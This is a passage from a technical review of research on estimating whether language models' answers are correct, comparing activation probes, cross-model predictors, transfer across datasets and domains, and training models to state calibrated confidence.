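A probe on the answering model's activations might detect something undetectable from outside that model, such as a failed attempt to recall a fact. Or it might detect only that the question is hard, which another model's activations would also reveal. Ashuach and colleagues tried to distinguish these possibilities in *Masked by Consensus*.

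The researchers used three answering models of similar size: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Each model answered factual questions from Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA and mathematics problems from MATH and GSM1K. They then trained linear probes to predict whether a given model's answer would be right. For Llama, one probe used Llama's own activations at the end of the question, before it answered. Others used the activations of Gemma, Qwen or an embedding model for the same question. All of these probes were trained on Llama's correctness labels, so they differed only in which model's activations they used.

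On all the test questions combined, a model's own activations had no consistent advantage. In mathematics, probes on other models did just as well. On factual questions, they matched the model's own probe for Llama and Qwen, and only Gemma's own probe did better. But Gemma's activations were usually also the best outside source for predicting the other two models, so they may represent questions better.

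Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between the models hid a real difference. Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems, so a probe on Gemma's activations that detects whether Gemma will succeed is usually right about Llama too. They scored the unchanged probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. Depending on the pair of models, these subsets had 1,588 to 2,320 of the 10,000 TriviaQA questions, but only 142 to 216 of the roughly 1,000 GSM1K problems.

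On these questions, a model's own activations gave better predictions in all nine combinations of three models and three factual datasets, and every difference was statistically significant. A further run also included Qwen-3-32B, both as an answering model and as a source of activations. The table shows the AUROC of a model's own probe minus that of the best probe on another model, averaged over layers.

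| Dataset | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen-3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mintaka | +0.023 | +0.032 | +0.016 | 0.000 |
| TriviaQA | +0.034 | +0.018 | +0.015 | +0.022 |
| HotpotQA | +0.025 | +0.020 | +0.015 | +0.015 |
| MATH | −0.010 | −0.011 | −0.004 | −0.009 |

In mathematics, by contrast, the three smaller models' own probes did worse than the best outside probe on GSM1K, by 0.09 to 0.15 at the best layers, though the size of that gap is uncertain because there were so few problems.

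The advantage on factual questions is near zero in the network's early layers, becomes reliably positive between a quarter and two fifths of the way through, and then grows. Ashuach and colleagues think this fits a model retrieving facts from memory, since each model has memorised different facts. In mathematics, difficulty would depend more on the problem itself, which any model can represent. They note that their evidence is correlational and does not cover coding or common-sense questions.

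The advantage is real but small, and the probes that have it perform poorly. The paper also reports each difference as a share of the gap between the best outside probe's AUROC and a perfect score. For Gemma on TriviaQA, the difference of 0.034 is 6.8% of that gap, so the gap is about 0.50. This puts the outside probe's AUROC at about 0.50 and that of Gemma's own probe at about 0.53. By the same calculation, the three smaller models' own factual probes all score between about 0.50 and 0.57. Where two models disagree, even the answering model's own activations barely predict which answers are right.

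The subset also puts the outside probe at a disadvantage. If a probe on Llama's activations partly detects whether Llama will succeed, it has to do badly on questions where Gemma got the opposite result. The comparison is therefore good evidence that activations contain information specific to one model, but it overstates what a user would gain from access to them. Over all the factual questions, the largest gain in the run with Qwen-3-32B was 0.021. The outside probe would have the same disadvantage in mathematics if its activations contained model-specific information there, so the lack of a gap supports the claim that they don't contain it.

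### One predictor for many models

Xiao and colleagues took the opposite approach in *Generalized Correctness Models*, training one predictor on the results of many models instead of looking for knowledge that only one model has. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the combined correctness labels for responses from eight Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The predictor uses the answering model's name, the question and the response. They compared it with dedicated predictors, each trained on one model's answers to the dataset used in the test.

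| Test | Shared predictor: AUROC | Shared predictor: ECE | Dedicated predictor: AUROC | Dedicated predictor: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, average of the eight models | 0.866 | 0.024 | 0.825 | 0.026 |
| MMLU, Phi-3-mini (new model) | 0.876 | 0.017 | 0.853 | 0.026 |
| MMLU, Qwen3-32B (new model) | 0.877 | 0.029 | 0.876 | 0.022 |
| TriviaQA (new dataset) | 0.896 | 0.105 | 0.895 | 0.023 |

The shared predictor ranked answers at least as well as the dedicated ones, even for two models whose answers were not in its training data, though it had about eight times as many labelled answers to learn from as each dedicated predictor. Its ranking transferred to TriviaQA but its calibration did not, and recalibrating with 5% of the TriviaQA data cut the ECE to 0.031. Xiao and colleagues conclude that transfer is easier between models than between datasets, and that confidence estimation is "a cross-model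 skill" learned from records of past answers rather than a form of introspection.

The tests on new models give less support to a claim about new domains. Phi-3-mini and Qwen3-32B were new, but their questions came from the same exam set as the training questions. Models tend to score poorly on the same subjects. In ten MMLU subjects, the standard deviation of accuracy across the models was less than five percentage points. A predictor that has learned from eight models which subjects are hard can use this to make predictions for a ninth.

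The TriviaQA result is better evidence because all the answers come from TriviaQA, so a predictor cannot gain by distinguishing that dataset from MMLU. It can still check the answers against its own knowledge, however. On MMLU, seeing the chosen option as well as the question raised the shared predictor's accuracy by seven percentage points, compared with four for a dedicated predictor. Removing the answering model's name lowered the AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.847. Much of the cross-model skill may therefore be ordinary answer checking, which transfers to a new dataset as long as the predictor has the relevant knowledge.

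### How far the two studies conflict

Neither study finds a reliable advantage for self-prediction on ordinary test sets, which is the result that matters most to someone choosing an estimator. They disagree on whether models have any private information about their own correctness. Xiao and colleagues say there is little or none, while Ashuach and colleagues find some for factual questions after removing the cases where models agree.

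Some of the difference comes from the predictors' inputs. Ashuach and colleagues' probes had only the question. Xiao and colleagues tested predictors with and without the response, and the response changes the result. With the response, Qwen2.5-72B predicted whether Llama3-70B's answers were correct with an AUROC of 0.875, while Llama reached only 0.788 on its own answers. Qwen knows more of the answers, and a model that has made a mistake may well repeat it when it judges its own answer.

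The question-only results are consistent with a small amount of self-knowledge. Stronger models predict better in general, so the fair comparison is whether a model's lead over another is larger when predicting its own results than when predicting the other model's. Qwen2.5-72B beat Llama3-70B by 0.031 in predicting Qwen's results and by 0.006 in predicting Llama's, a difference of 0.025 in favour of self-prediction. The same calculation gives 0.018 for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, and 0.010 for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B. Chance could explain any one of these differences, but all three favour self-prediction and are about as large as the gaps in *Masked by Consensus*.

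The conflict is therefore mostly about wording. A model's activations seem to contain a little private information about whether it can recall a fact, but how hard the question is for models in general and what the predictor itself knows matter much more. In a transfer test, a probe with access to the answering model's activations may therefore not measure anything specific to that model.

### Format, length and likelihood

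Probes can also use features of the text that are unrelated to the subject. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on the activations of two Qwen3 models as they worked on hard mathematics problems. It predicted whether the final answer was right with an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier that used only 11 features of the text, such as the number of sentences and how often the model backtracked, reached 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger. The researchers had decided in advance that a probe needed a lead of 0.05 to count as using information from the activations, and the probe fell short of that for both models. It did add some information, because combining its score with the text features improved the result.

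Some benchmarks reveal the label through their text. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) examined six hallucination-detection datasets and found that four include both a correct and a hallucinated answer in the prompt. On one of these, HaluEval, word overlap between the two answers had an AUROC of 0.98 without using any activations. This measure needs the reference answer, so it can't be used as an estimator, but it shows that a probe can do well on HaluEval by picking up wording.

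On the two datasets without this flaw, most of the 22 methods scored close to chance. Two trained probes still reached about 0.91 on HaluBench, but HaluBench mixes several domains, and the word-overlap control does not test whether the probes were telling the domains apart. On RAGTruth every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57, but this does not justify Hussain and Kantarcioglu's claim that RAGTruth is unsolved. They used 500 examples, while Rathmayr and colleagues trained on 15,090 and got at least 0.77 within every task. However, *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) attributes most of a leading detector's score on RAGTruth to a spurious correlation in the data.

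A subtler problem is that a probe can detect improbable text instead of false statements. Researchers often train probes on true statements and false ones made by swapping in a random word, such as "Hydrogen has an atomic number of 34". A language model assigns low probability to many of these false statements, which lets the probe separate them from the true ones. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* by choosing false statements that the model found about as probable as the true ones. With Llama 2-7b, the accuracy of a probe trained on the original statements fell from 83% to 74%, where guessing gives 50%. Likelihood therefore explains some of the original result but not most of it.

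The probes did much worse on answers that the model had written itself. Servedio and colleagues trained and tested them on Llama's answers to TriviaQA questions, and average accuracy was at most 59%. They suggest this is because the facts in TriviaQA are more nuanced. Another possible explanation is that they kept only questions that the model got right about half the time over ten attempts, so a probe could gain nothing from recognising hard questions and had to judge each answer.

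Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) describe in *Inside-Out* how ordinary training data can encourage this dependence on the question. If a model answers each question once, most right answers belong to questions it knows and most wrong answers to questions it doesn't. A probe trained on those labels may learn to detect whether the model knows the topic. They trained their own probe only on questions where the model's most likely answer was right, and paired each right answer with a wrong one sampled from the same model. This should force the probe to compare answers, but they did not test whether this method works better than ordinary training.

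### When it helps to know the hard topics

An estimator that recognises hard topics is useful for some users. Consider the two datasets of 100 questions again, and suppose a company receives both kinds of question in equal numbers and can check half of the answers. If it checks every answer with a confidence of 0.3, it finds 70 of the 80 errors, compared with 40 if it checks at random. A question-only estimator can also run before the model answers, so the company could send hard questions to a stronger model or a person.

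This benefit depends on the mix of questions. A company that receives only the second kind gets the same confidence for every answer, so checking half of them finds 35 of the 70 errors on average, no better than choosing at random. The benefit also depends on the base rates staying the same. If an update to the answering model raised its accuracy on the second kind to 90% and lowered it on the first to 30%, checking the answers with low confidence would find only 10 of the 80 errors. An estimator that learned in training which topics are hard may also have no basis for its confidence when the topic is new.

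Pooled AUROC is therefore a fair measure for someone whose questions have the same mix of topics as the test set. A law firm that asks a model only about contracts needs the AUROC on contract questions alone, because it has to tell wrong answers from right ones within that topic.

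## What transfer experiments have found

Early experiments on transfer were mostly discouraging. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath et al. trained Anthropic's models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado et al., 2025) reports that this worked satisfactorily overall but less well on new tasks. Kapoor et al. (2024) argued that models must be taught to know what they don't know, and fine-tuned them to report a numerical confidence. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang et al., 2025) cites that work for the finding that probes can get much worse on new data. Orgad et al. (2024) found that error detectors trained on one dataset transferred only to a limited extent. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (Bhandari et al., 2026) cites their work for the possibility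 that models have no general signal of whether their own answers are right.

Later experiments show more precisely where transfer fails, though they have not overturned these findings. A probe trained on one set of mathematics problems usually ranks answers well on another, and a probe trained on trivia usually does so on other factual questions. Results across subjects vary much more. Some failures have less to do with the subject than with the base rate or how researchers built the training labels.

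### Reading a transfer grid

The standard experiment is to train one estimator on each of several datasets and test every estimator on every dataset. The results form a grid, with a row for each training set and a column for each test set. The grid below is for linear probes that Yang and colleagues trained on Qwen3-8B's activations. Each probe predicts how often the model would answer a question correctly over repeated attempts. The score is the mean squared error, so lower is better.

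| Training set | TriviaQA | SimpleQA | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | MMLU | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | **0.12** | *0.06* | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| SimpleQA | *0.43* | **0.03** | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| GSM8K | 0.22 | 0.52 | **0.04** | *0.07* | *0.16* | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| MATH | 0.32 | 0.86 | *0.04* | **0.05** | *0.08* | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| AIME | 0.22 | 0.44 | *0.10* | *0.12* | **0.06** | 0.15 | 0.16 |
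| MMLU | 0.26 | 0.62 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.30 | **0.10** | *0.16* |
| GPQA | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.12 | *0.17* | **0.16** |
| Base rate | 60% | 3% | 94% | 83% | 21% | 79% | 50% |

Bold figures on the diagonal are results from in-distribution tests. Italic figures are results on a new dataset in the same domain, and the rest are from out-of-domain tests. The domains follow Yang and colleagues' division into factual knowledge, mathematics and general exams.

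Each row shows how one estimator scores on different sets of questions. The GSM8K probe scores 0.04 on GSM8K and 0.22 on TriviaQA, a transfer gap of 0.18. Part of this gap arises because TriviaQA is harder to predict, as even the probe trained on it scores 0.12. Each column compares estimators with different training on the same questions, so the test's difficulty, answer format and base rate cannot affect the comparison. On TriviaQA, training on GSM8K instead of TriviaQA worsens the score by 0.10. The other 0.08 of the gap comes from the change of test set.

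Comparing estimators down a column is only a useful test of transfer if the estimator on the diagonal is good. In the GPQA column, the MMLU probe does as well as the GPQA probe, but this isn't evidence of good transfer because the GPQA probe had no skill itself. It had only 348 training questions, and its predictions had a rank correlation of −0.01 with the true shares of right answers.

Estimators often score well when tested on the same dataset they were trained on. In *LLM Microscope*, for example, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained separate classifiers on TriviaQA and MMLU, which predicted whether answers were right with about 75% accuracy. Such scores alone are not evidence of transfer.

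### New datasets and new domains

Yang and colleagues conclude that probes generalise reasonably well to new datasets in the same domain but not consistently to new domains. They made the same grid for Olmo-3-7B-Instruct and gpt-oss-20b, which gives 30 same-domain and 96 out-of-domain tests in total. Their baseline is a confidence drawn at random between 0 and 1. With μ the base rate and σ² the variance of the shares of right answers, its expected score is

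random confidence = 1/3 − μ + μ² + σ²

always 0.5 = 1/4 − μ + μ² + σ²

The second line shows that answering 0.5 every time would score 1/12, or 0.083, better on any dataset. That constant answer sets a fairer minimum for a useful probe. The table gives the number of probes that pass each test. The counts for the 0.5 test are approximate because several probes score close to the constant answer's score.

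| Baseline the probe has to beat | Same-domain tests | Out-of-domain tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random confidence | 26 of 30 | 67 of 96 |
| Always 0.5 | 24 of 30 | 39 of 96 |
| Always 0.5, leaving out SimpleQA | 21 of 24 | 38 of 66 |

SimpleQA needs separate treatment because the three models got only 2% to 4% of it right, so a probe trained on it learns that nearly every answer is wrong. If the average confidence of Qwen3-8B's SimpleQA probe stayed at 3% on TriviaQA, where 60% of the model's answers are correct, its score would be (0.60 − 0.03)² = 0.32 at best, however well it ranked the questions. It scored 0.43, worse than any other probe, including those trained on mathematics, even though SimpleQA and TriviaQA are in the same domain. The SimpleQA probes for the other two models also had the worst scores on TriviaQA.

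The TriviaQA probe's score of 0.06 on SimpleQA looks excellent but is worse than that of a constant confidence of 3%, which would score at most 0.03 × 0.97 = 0.03. The MATH probe's 0.86 on SimpleQA is about what a probe would get by giving every question a confidence of 95%.

Without SimpleQA, probes still beat 0.5 more often in the same domain (21 of 24) than in a new one (38 of 66). Some of that difference could still come from base rates, but these barely differ for gpt-oss-20b, which got 65% of TriviaQA, 67% of GPQA and 69% of AIME right. On TriviaQA, the probe trained on TriviaQA scored 0.103, while those trained on GPQA and AIME scored 0.222 and 0.239. A constant of 0.65 would score at most 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.228, so the AIME probe did worse than the constant. The small difference in base rates cannot explain these gaps. The GPQA and AIME probes may have ranked the trivia questions badly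 or given them scores that were too extreme, but the grid has no ranking measure to distinguish the two.

Training on two domains at once helped on some datasets and hurt on others. A probe trained on both TriviaQA and GSM8K did not score very badly on SimpleQA, as the GSM8K probe did, and for all three models it did better on AIME than either single-dataset probe. Yang and colleagues therefore say that varied data helps with new datasets in the training domains. But on MATH, the combined probe did worse than the GSM8K probe for all three models, with the largest gap for Qwen3-8B (0.138 against 0.068). On MMLU, combining the datasets helped one model and hurt two.

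### Between mathematics and logic

Zhang and colleagues measured ranking as well as calibration. Their probes predict whether the provisional answers a reasoning model reaches before its final one are correct. They divided the reasoning text much as RMCB does, used Gemini 2.0 Flash to mark the answer in each piece, and trained a small network on the model's activations at the end of each piece. In many cases a linear probe was enough. Besides three mathematics sets, they used KnowLogic, which has multiple-choice logic questions that also draw on common sense. The table gives AUROC, then ECE, for R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

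| Training set | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 / 0.05 | 0.80 / 0.08 | 0.69 / 0.25 | 0.56 / 0.10 |
| MATH | 0.83 / 0.04 | 0.84 / 0.03 | 0.76 / 0.28 | 0.63 / 0.08 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 / 0.17 | 0.74 / 0.19 | 0.81 / 0.31 | 0.67 / 0.07 |

Probes transfer between GSM8K and MATH with almost no loss in performance. The logic probe also ranks mathematics answers fairly well, but its ECE on them is at least three times that of a probe trained on the dataset being tested. The AUROCs in the KnowLogic column are low partly because of the dataset itself, since even the probe trained on KnowLogic reaches only 0.67 on it.

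On AIME, all three probes are poorly calibrated, while a probe trained on older AIME problems has an ECE of 0.10. The main reason seems to be that AIME is harder. The accuracy, precision and recall that Zhang and colleagues report for the AIME probe imply that only about 12% of the provisional answers in the AIME test were right, and the same calculation gives about 70% for MATH. The MATH probe's average confidence must therefore have been close to 0.7 on MATH. Its ECE on AIME is 0.28, and ECE is at least as large as the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, so its average confidence there was at most 0.12 + 0.28 = 0.40. The probe's average confidence therefore fell a great deal on the harder problems, though not by enough, which is a less crude failure than the ECE alone would suggest.

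The AIME test has only 30 problems, and about 38 of its 323 provisional answers were right. These numbers are too small to conclude anything from the logic probe's AUROC of 0.81, which is higher than either mathematics probe's.

Zhang and colleagues say that transfer between logic and mathematics is unstable, and results from their other five models support this more for calibration than for ranking. Across all six models, logic probes had AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.89 on MATH, but their ECE on GSM8K ranged from 0.07 to 0.36. Transfer can also fail within mathematics, as when QwQ-32B's MATH probe had an AUROC of only 0.55 on GSM8K. The transfer gaps reported for the other five models are unreliable because their tables repeat the 8B model's in-distribution scores almost unchanged. For QwQ-32B on MATH, the transfer table gives an in-distribution ECE of 0.03, while the paper's main table gives 0.13.

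### From trivia to other questions

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained on TriviaQA and tested on five other datasets, using six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They averaged a model's activations over the questions it got right and over those it got wrong, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction. A new question's score is how far its activations lie along that direction. The score is not a probability, so the experiment measures only how well it ranks questions. They compared this score with a classifier trained on OpenAI's embeddings of the question text and with the model's stated confidence. The table shows each method's AUROC averaged over the six models.

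| Test set | Direction in activations | Classifier on question text | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (in-distribution) | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Countries of cities | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| GSM8K | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The text classifier is the best method on TriviaQA but does worse than the direction on every other set except GSM8K, where all three methods are close to guessing. A developer who chose between the classifier and the direction using an in-distribution test would have picked the classifier, which transfers worse.

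The paper concludes that prediction works poorly on mathematical reasoning. Its results suggest that the failure is specific to word problems that take several steps, because the direction learned from trivia ranks simple sums such as "What is 5 plus 2?" better than it ranks trivia. Too little training data does not explain the failure, since the direction worked well on the other sets with as few as 160 TriviaQA questions but stayed near chance on GSM8K even with all 48,540.

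The way the models answered probably contributed. They got only 11% to 44% of GSM8K right. Llama 3.3 70B got 36%, while Phi-4-mini, a far smaller model, got 97% in RMCB. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used a short prompt with three examples and did not ask for reasoning, so the models probably answered without written working. In that case, the labels show which word problems a model can solve without writing out its reasoning. An estimator for models that do write it out could do better or worse.

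Transfer also depends on which layer the direction comes from. The researchers picked the layer that worked best on TriviaQA, and for Llama 3.3 70B the direction from that layer had an AUROC of 0.50 on GSM8K. The direction from another layer reached 0.63, but finding that layer requires GSM8K labels.

Most of the directions trained on the other datasets were nearly at right angles to each other, which suggests that each picked up cues specific to its dataset. The direction trained on TriviaQA transferred best, probably because TriviaQA's questions cover many topics.

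A probe trained on ordinary right-or-wrong labels can learn, for example, that long answers tend to be wrong. Bhandari and colleagues tried to remove such cues by changing the labels. They added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to detect whether that word was correct. Each answer can appear with either word, and they balanced the combinations so that an answer's length or style doesn't predict the label. The probe has to combine the added word with whatever the model represents about the answer. They trained on TriviaQA and tested on HaluEval and PopQA, which is about less well-known people and things. The table compares AUROCs for this scheme and for ordinary labels.

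| Answering model | Labels | TriviaQA | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b | True/False | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Gemma-2-2b | Ordinary | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | True/False | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Ordinary | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | True/False | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Ordinary | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.59 |

For Gemma and Llama, probes trained with ordinary labels do better than True/False probes on TriviaQA and worse on both new datasets, as one would expect if ordinary probes rely on cues specific to TriviaQA. Qwen does not fit this pattern. The probes also differ in more than their labels, because True/False probes use activations at the added word and ordinary probes use those at the end of the answer. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that separating the two effects needs another experiment.

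They say their results rule out the idea that models lack a transferable signal of correctness. That is true for factual questions, but all three datasets contain only factual questions, so the experiment does not test whether the signal extends to mathematics or law.

The PopQA results have a labelling problem because models often responded to its ambiguous questions by asking for clarification, which the automatic marking counted as a wrong answer. For Qwen, a simple difference of averages reached 0.67 on PopQA, compared with 0.57 for the neural network, although the difference of averages was by far the weaker method on TriviaQA.

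### Training models to state their confidence

Another approach is to train the answering model itself, so that the percentage it states becomes accurate. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reasoning model gets a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a sure answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence q with each answer and subtracted the Brier score from the reward:

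reward = y − (q − y)², where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one

If an answer has a chance p of being right and the model states a confidence of q, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)². This is highest when q = p, because the Brier score is a proper scoring rule. With p = 0.6, stating 0.6 earns 0.36 on average and stating 1 earns 0.20. The maximum, p², also rises with p, so the reward doesn't favor a worse answer whose correctness is easier to predict. A logarithmic penalty would. An answer with a 30% chance of being right would earn −0.31 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of zero would earn 0.

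Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each supplied with paragraphs of text. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model had to detect missing evidence. The six unseen datasets were TriviaQA, SimpleQA, CommonsenseQA, GPQA, GSM8K and MATH-500. The classifier and the probe in the table score answers from a second copy of the model that was trained with the ordinary reward.

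| Method | HotpotQA: AUROC | HotpotQA: ECE | Unseen sets: AUROC | Unseen sets: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, untrained | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Stated confidence, trained | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| Separate classifier | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Linear probe | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.38 |

The trained model ranks answers about as well on the unseen sets as on HotpotQA, but its ECE is seven times as high, at 0.21. That is still about half the untrained model's ECE. Xiao and colleagues' shared predictor also kept its ranking quality but lost calibration when they moved it from MMLU to TriviaQA. The separate classifier, which is as large as the answering model, ranks answers nearly as well as the trained model on HotpotQA but loses half of its advantage over guessing on the unseen sets.

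Differences in question difficulty probably explain part of the rise in ECE. The unseen sets range from elementary word problems to obscure facts, and Michael and colleagues found that stated confidence is too high on hard questions and too low on the easiest ones.

Supervised training on confidence statements can improve calibration but make confidence scores worse at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, fine-tuning alone cut the ECE from 0.344 to 0.142 on familiar datasets and from 0.469 to 0.255 on new ones, but the AUROC on the new datasets fell from 0.657 to 0.612. Fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning gave the best overall results. When Damani and colleagues trained on mathematics, a short round of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning gave the best calibration on other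 subjects but made the model's answers on those subjects clearly less accurate.

Trained models also tend to use only a few confidence values. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that, on programming problems, models trained with Damani and colleagues' reward gave the same few values to right and wrong answers. These ties limit how well confidence can rank right answers above wrong ones. The paper's alternative method derives confidence from the model's output probabilities instead of the text it writes.

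Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Sampling to Cognition*, got much better calibration on new datasets. They had Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B answer each training question ten times. The target for the stated confidence depended on the share of right answers and on whether the wrong ones agreed, since repeating one wrong answer suggests a firm false belief. They trained on TriviaQA and CommonsenseQA and tested on these and four unseen sets. Over all six, the average ECE fell from 0.254 to 0.064 and the average AUROC rose from 0.565 to 0.673. The average ECE on the four unseen sets was therefore at most 6 × 0.064 / 4 = 0.096, which assumes an ECE of zero on the two familiar sets.

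This is less than half the ECE that Damani and colleagues report, but the tests were easier to transfer to. The unseen sets cover science, sports and everyday reasoning, and they offer a fixed choice of answers, as CommonsenseQA does. None contains multi-step mathematics or questions as hard as SimpleQA's. The two results therefore don't show which training method transfers better.

*Confidence is Not Universal* (ICML 2026) reports the least favourable result for general confidence training. It divides tasks into those that require reasoning and those that require finding or copying information from a text. Training a model's stated confidence on one kind of task carried over to other tasks of that kind, but worsened both calibration and accuracy on tasks of the other kind. The proposed explanation is that confidence concerns whether the reasoning is sound in the first kind of task, and whether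 the model has found the right passage in the second. Training the model to treat these as separate uncertainties restored transfer between the two kinds, using only supervised fine-tuning.

Damani and colleagues' results seem to conflict with this, because they trained on HotpotQA, whose questions come with supporting paragraphs, and calibration improved on a group of datasets that included mathematics. HotpotQA may belong to both kinds, since its questions also require combining several facts. Reinforcement learning may also transfer better than supervised training. Or calibration may have got worse on some of the six datasets even though the average improved. Separate results for the mathematics sets, before and after training on HotpotQA, would help decide between these explanations.

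### Which tests each study includes

The table sorts the main studies by subject, using the three kinds of test. The last column lists a factor other than subject that could explain why transfer was good or poor.

| Study | In-distribution | Same-domain | Out-of-domain | Other possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Four sets | Between mathematics sets | Between mathematics and logic | Difficulty: few right answers on AIME |
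| Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues | Six sets | Trivia to people, cities and medals | Trivia to arithmetic and GSM8K | Format: GSM8K probably answered without working |
| Yang and colleagues | Seven sets | 10 pairs | 32 pairs | Base rate: from 2% to 96% |
| Bhandari and colleagues | TriviaQA | HaluEval, PopQA | **None** | Format: requests for clarification marked wrong |
| Damani and colleagues | HotpotQA | TriviaQA, SimpleQA | GSM8K, MATH-500, GPQA, CommonsenseQA | Difficulty and format: missing paragraphs in training only |
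| Li and colleagues | TriviaQA, CommonsenseQA | SportQA, StrategyQA | ScienceQA, ARC-Challenge | Format: fixed choices in training and test |
| Khanmohammadi and colleagues (RMCB) | **None** | Four pairs | **None scored separately** | Base rate, and a doubtful answer key |

Some of these placements are debatable. TriviaQA includes questions about science, so the subjects of ScienceQA and ARC-Challenge are not entirely new to Li and colleagues' models. Damani and colleagues' main results average the same-domain and out-of-domain sets together, so they do not show whether a new subject is harder than a new dataset. *Confidence is Not Universal* is not in the table because it groups tasks by skill.

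Zhang et al., Moreno Cencerrado et al. and Yang et al. also trained estimators on most or all of the new datasets, so their results can distinguish poor transfer from a hard test set. Bhandari et al. trained only on TriviaQA, so the low AUROCs on PopQA could have either cause.

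## Which signal survives a change of domain

Transfer experiments measure how well an estimator does on new questions, but not what it has learned to detect. To investigate this, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy (*LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, 2026). On questions close to the training data, the trained confidence followed accuracy. On other questions, it followed how strongly the model favoured one answer, whether or not that answer was right.

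### Accuracy and output consistency

All the questions were multiple choice, and the models answered without written reasoning. Yax and colleagues could therefore read the probability of each option directly instead of sampling answers. If pⱼ is the probability of option j and M is the number of options, their two measures for a question are

accuracy = p(correct option)

output consistency = 1 − H / ln M, where H = −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ

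H is the entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are. Consistency is 0 when all options have the same probability and 1 when one option has all the probability. The formula doesn't use the correct answer, so consistency can be computed without labels. The table gives three invented examples with four options each.

| Probabilities of A, B, C, D | Correct option | Accuracy | Consistency |
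|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | A | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | B | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | A | 0.25 | 0.00 |

In the middle row, the model consistently gives the same wrong answer. An estimator that tracks accuracy gives this answer a confidence of 0.01, while one that tracks consistency gives it the same high confidence as the right answer in the row above.

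### How the study held out categories

The models came from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Phi families, and most had 3 to 9 billion parameters. Yax and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of each model, together with a linear probe on its final layer, to predict the original model's accuracy on each question. The copy read the question and options but did not answer.

The questions came from MMLU-Pro, MedMCQA and a set of 120,000 generated arithmetic problems. MMLU-Pro and the arithmetic set each had a version with four options and one with ten, giving five datasets. The ten models averaged 54% on the held-out MedMCQA questions. That average makes a faulty answer key an even more likely explanation for the near-chance MedMCQA scores in RMCB.

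Yax and colleagues put each category entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. They generated 10,000 random splits of each dataset and kept the one with the lowest value of

|training share − 0.9| + average over models of |training accuracy − test accuracy|

The test categories were computer science, history and philosophy in MMLU-Pro; ophthalmology, physiology and skin in MedMCQA; and multiplication by a one-digit number in the arithmetic set. The average accuracy gap between training and test questions was 0.7 to 4.4 percentage points, so a change in base rate can explain little of the difference between them. Most transfer experiments don't have such similar accuracy in training and testing. The tests on a different dataset don't have it either, because average accuracy on the five test sets ranged from 22% to 54%.

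### Near and far from the training questions

Before training, the confidence that the models stated as written percentages had an average correlation of 0.04 with their accuracy on the test categories. After training, the correlation was 0.73, but this confidence was measured with a probe. Some of the increase may come from the change of method.

A high correlation with accuracy does not prove that confidence follows accuracy, because a competent model's consistency and accuracy usually rise together. Yax and colleagues therefore compared two correlations:

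Δr = r(confidence, accuracy) − r(confidence, consistency)

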